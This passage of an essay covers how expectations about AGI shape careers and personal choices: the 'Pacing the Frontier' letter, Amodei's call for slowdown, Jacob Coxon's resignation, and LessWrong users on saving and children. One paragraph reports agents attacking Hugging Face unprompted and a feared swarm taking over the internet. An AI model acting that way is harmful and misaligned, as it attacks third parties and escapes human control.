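The newsletter writer Zvi objects that Anthropic also makes its rivals race harder towards superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that this is a poor trade if even the industry's best safety practices are badly inadequate. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or how Amodei would find out if he were wrong. An engineer who joins Anthropic helps it set an example but also helps it go faster, so before taking the job she needs some reason to believe that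 the first effect is larger.

### Asking for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but doesn't ask for a slowdown now. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatories and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

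An employee risks little by signing, especially when her employer agrees, so the letter is weak evidence of what the signatories would give up. But it addresses a real obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies increasingly expect to need a slowdown, but none feels able to slow down alone. Someone who agrees may do more good in government or in a campaign than by improving one company's safety team, since only an outside authority can make all the companies slow down together.

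Amodei joined the call in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried by the faster progress and by an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He had seen little point in the pause that others demanded in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much. Now he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

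According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman and Musk backed him, but President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In November Amodei proposed legislation including audits and speed limits for self-improving AI. He still opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. By December, Zvi was reporting that the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access they had promised. The subject reached presidents and company heads quickly, which gives campaigners some encouragement, but so far they have been promised more restrictions than they have won.

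### Leaving

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had considered moving to a safety role, but told reporters that even that would have felt like "being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew.

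Hubinger stayed in his job but replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. The two men had similar fears and chose differently. They seem to disagree about whether a safety researcher at a company racing to build AGI reduces the risk by more than he adds to it by speeding up the race. Knowing how often safety teams have delayed or changed a product would help answer that question more than another forecast of extinction would.

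A company can usually replace a researcher who resigns, so resigning does little by itself to slow the company down. Coxon's departure mattered mainly because his announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The New York City Council then invited him to testify at a hearing on 5 October about AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Most people who resign can't count on such a large audience. What they do next also matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and then created one of its strongest competitors.

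### Keeping an ordinary job

Many people can't get a job in AI safety, where competition is fierce, and many don't want one. Todd suggests that they help from their current positions by donating, explaining the issues to others, or building political support for a pause of a year or two at the critical moment. He notes that people who consider AI the most pressing cause often still donate to malaria nets, and he thinks this makes sense only if money achieves far less in AI than skilled work does. As a counterexample, he mentions METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Its staff told him they had about 30 excellent projects but only enough people for one or two in the next quarter.

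A specific view of the future can also lead someone to an ordinary career. In 2024 an AI researcher wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that humanity had about a 15 per cent chance of surviving the development of AI. He spent most of his week building a health technology company because he feared that, even if people kept control of the first AGIs, industries would gradually stop serving humans. He wanted there to be strong businesses with a commercial reason to keep humans alive and well. He also thought that helping patients would be worthwhile even if this plan failed.

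Others do nothing special because they see no way to help. One LessWrong user expects any superintelligence either to kill people or to keep them more or less as pets. The user treats this prospect like the risk of a fatal car accident, as a reason to use their time well but not something to plan around. This view is consistent if individuals really have no influence, but before accepting it, someone with useful skills should check whether they have looked for a way to help or just assumed there wasn't one.

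### Beliefs that come with the job

People's careers may shape their views of the future as well as follow from them. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to believe building AI is good for the world, and a campaigner has a professional reason to believe it is dangerous. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing a possible sale of shares while Amodei called for restraint. Some readers took his essay for marketing.

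Self-selection can also skew opinions inside a company, as it can in the surveys, even when nobody has changed their mind. If researchers who are relaxed about AI are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, the staff will be more relaxed than researchers in general. The reverse happens at a charity that recruits people to reduce AI risk. This is a reason to be careful with Todd's evidence for the fastest scenario, much of which comes from forecasters in the San Francisco Bay Area and people who work at the companies.

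A change of mind is more informative when it comes at the person's own expense. Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong. Anyone taking a job that might influence their judgement can write down beforehand what would make them leave. 80,000 Hours plans to do something similar by identifying signs that its focus on AGI was a mistake. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. That promise would be easier to trust if he listed the evidence that would convince him.

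### When the date is wrong

A plan that depends on doom or utopia by a certain year can go badly wrong if neither happens. Suppose a woman of 30 stops saving €3,600 a year because she expects the world to end or become extremely rich by the time she is 40. If she is right, she will have had €36,000 more to spend. If she is wrong and starts saving again at 40, she will be about €153,000 poorer at 65, assuming savings earn 5 per cent a year after inflation.

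The same applies to a student who drops out for a three-month course because she expects AGI in 2029. If Todd's slowest scenario occurs, she may spend decades without the degree. But a student who ignores AI and begins ten years of training for routine analysis is also assuming something about when AGI will arrive, even if she has never thought about it.

Some choices are reasonable in all three of Todd's scenarios. Learning to manage people or write clearly is useful in safety research, in government and in a hospital. Todd also recommends work on preventing pandemics, because it would make the world safer with or without AGI, and faster technological progress could make engineered diseases more likely. That might suit the commenter who wanted to study genetics. A geneticist could help detect new viruses now, benefit from AI as it improves, and still have a profession if progress stalls.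 But if the fastest scenario is right, she might do far more good by moving into AI policy this year, so she would have to decide how much of that chance to give up for a safer choice.

### What people say they changed

Yanni asked LessWrong users who expected AGI soon how they had changed their lives apart from careers and donations, for example by no longer saving for retirement, deciding against children, taking up smoking or seeing more of their families. The replies, some from before the 2024 US election, come from a few people who chose to answer, so they show only the range of what people do.

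An Anthropic employee who moved across the Pacific in 2021 to join the company advised against almost everything on the list except spending more time with family and friends. They believed that many researchers at RAND, a defence think tank, chose not to save for retirement during the Cold War. They thought people should save anyway, because it is not that expensive, and should not smoke.

Others had changed more. One lived very cheaply in order to keep doing research, saw little of family and friends, and didn't want children until the global poor could have longer lives too. Another had burned out, resigned and been unemployed for a long time, and saw no great task left for an individual. A third avoided learning skills that new software might soon replace. This person also saw more of their relatives, but only because everyone was ageing. They would see their relatives less if they believed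 AGI was near, since it might cure ageing and give them all much more time together. Someone who expects AGI to kill their parents can have a reason to visit them more often.

In another LessWrong discussion, people argued about whether to have children. One participant put the chance that AI kills any particular family within 20 years far below 1 per cent, and thought almost anyone who wanted to raise children still could. Another dreaded being unable to protect a newborn from a hostile superintelligence. A third thought it wrong to create a child one expects to die young. Someone replied that they would have wanted to be born even if their parents had known they would die at ten. The parent of a two-year-old said that if the world ended tomorrow, they would still have loved the two years with their son. One participant had begun urging their parents to look after their health and had warned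 their wife to expect frequent job changes.
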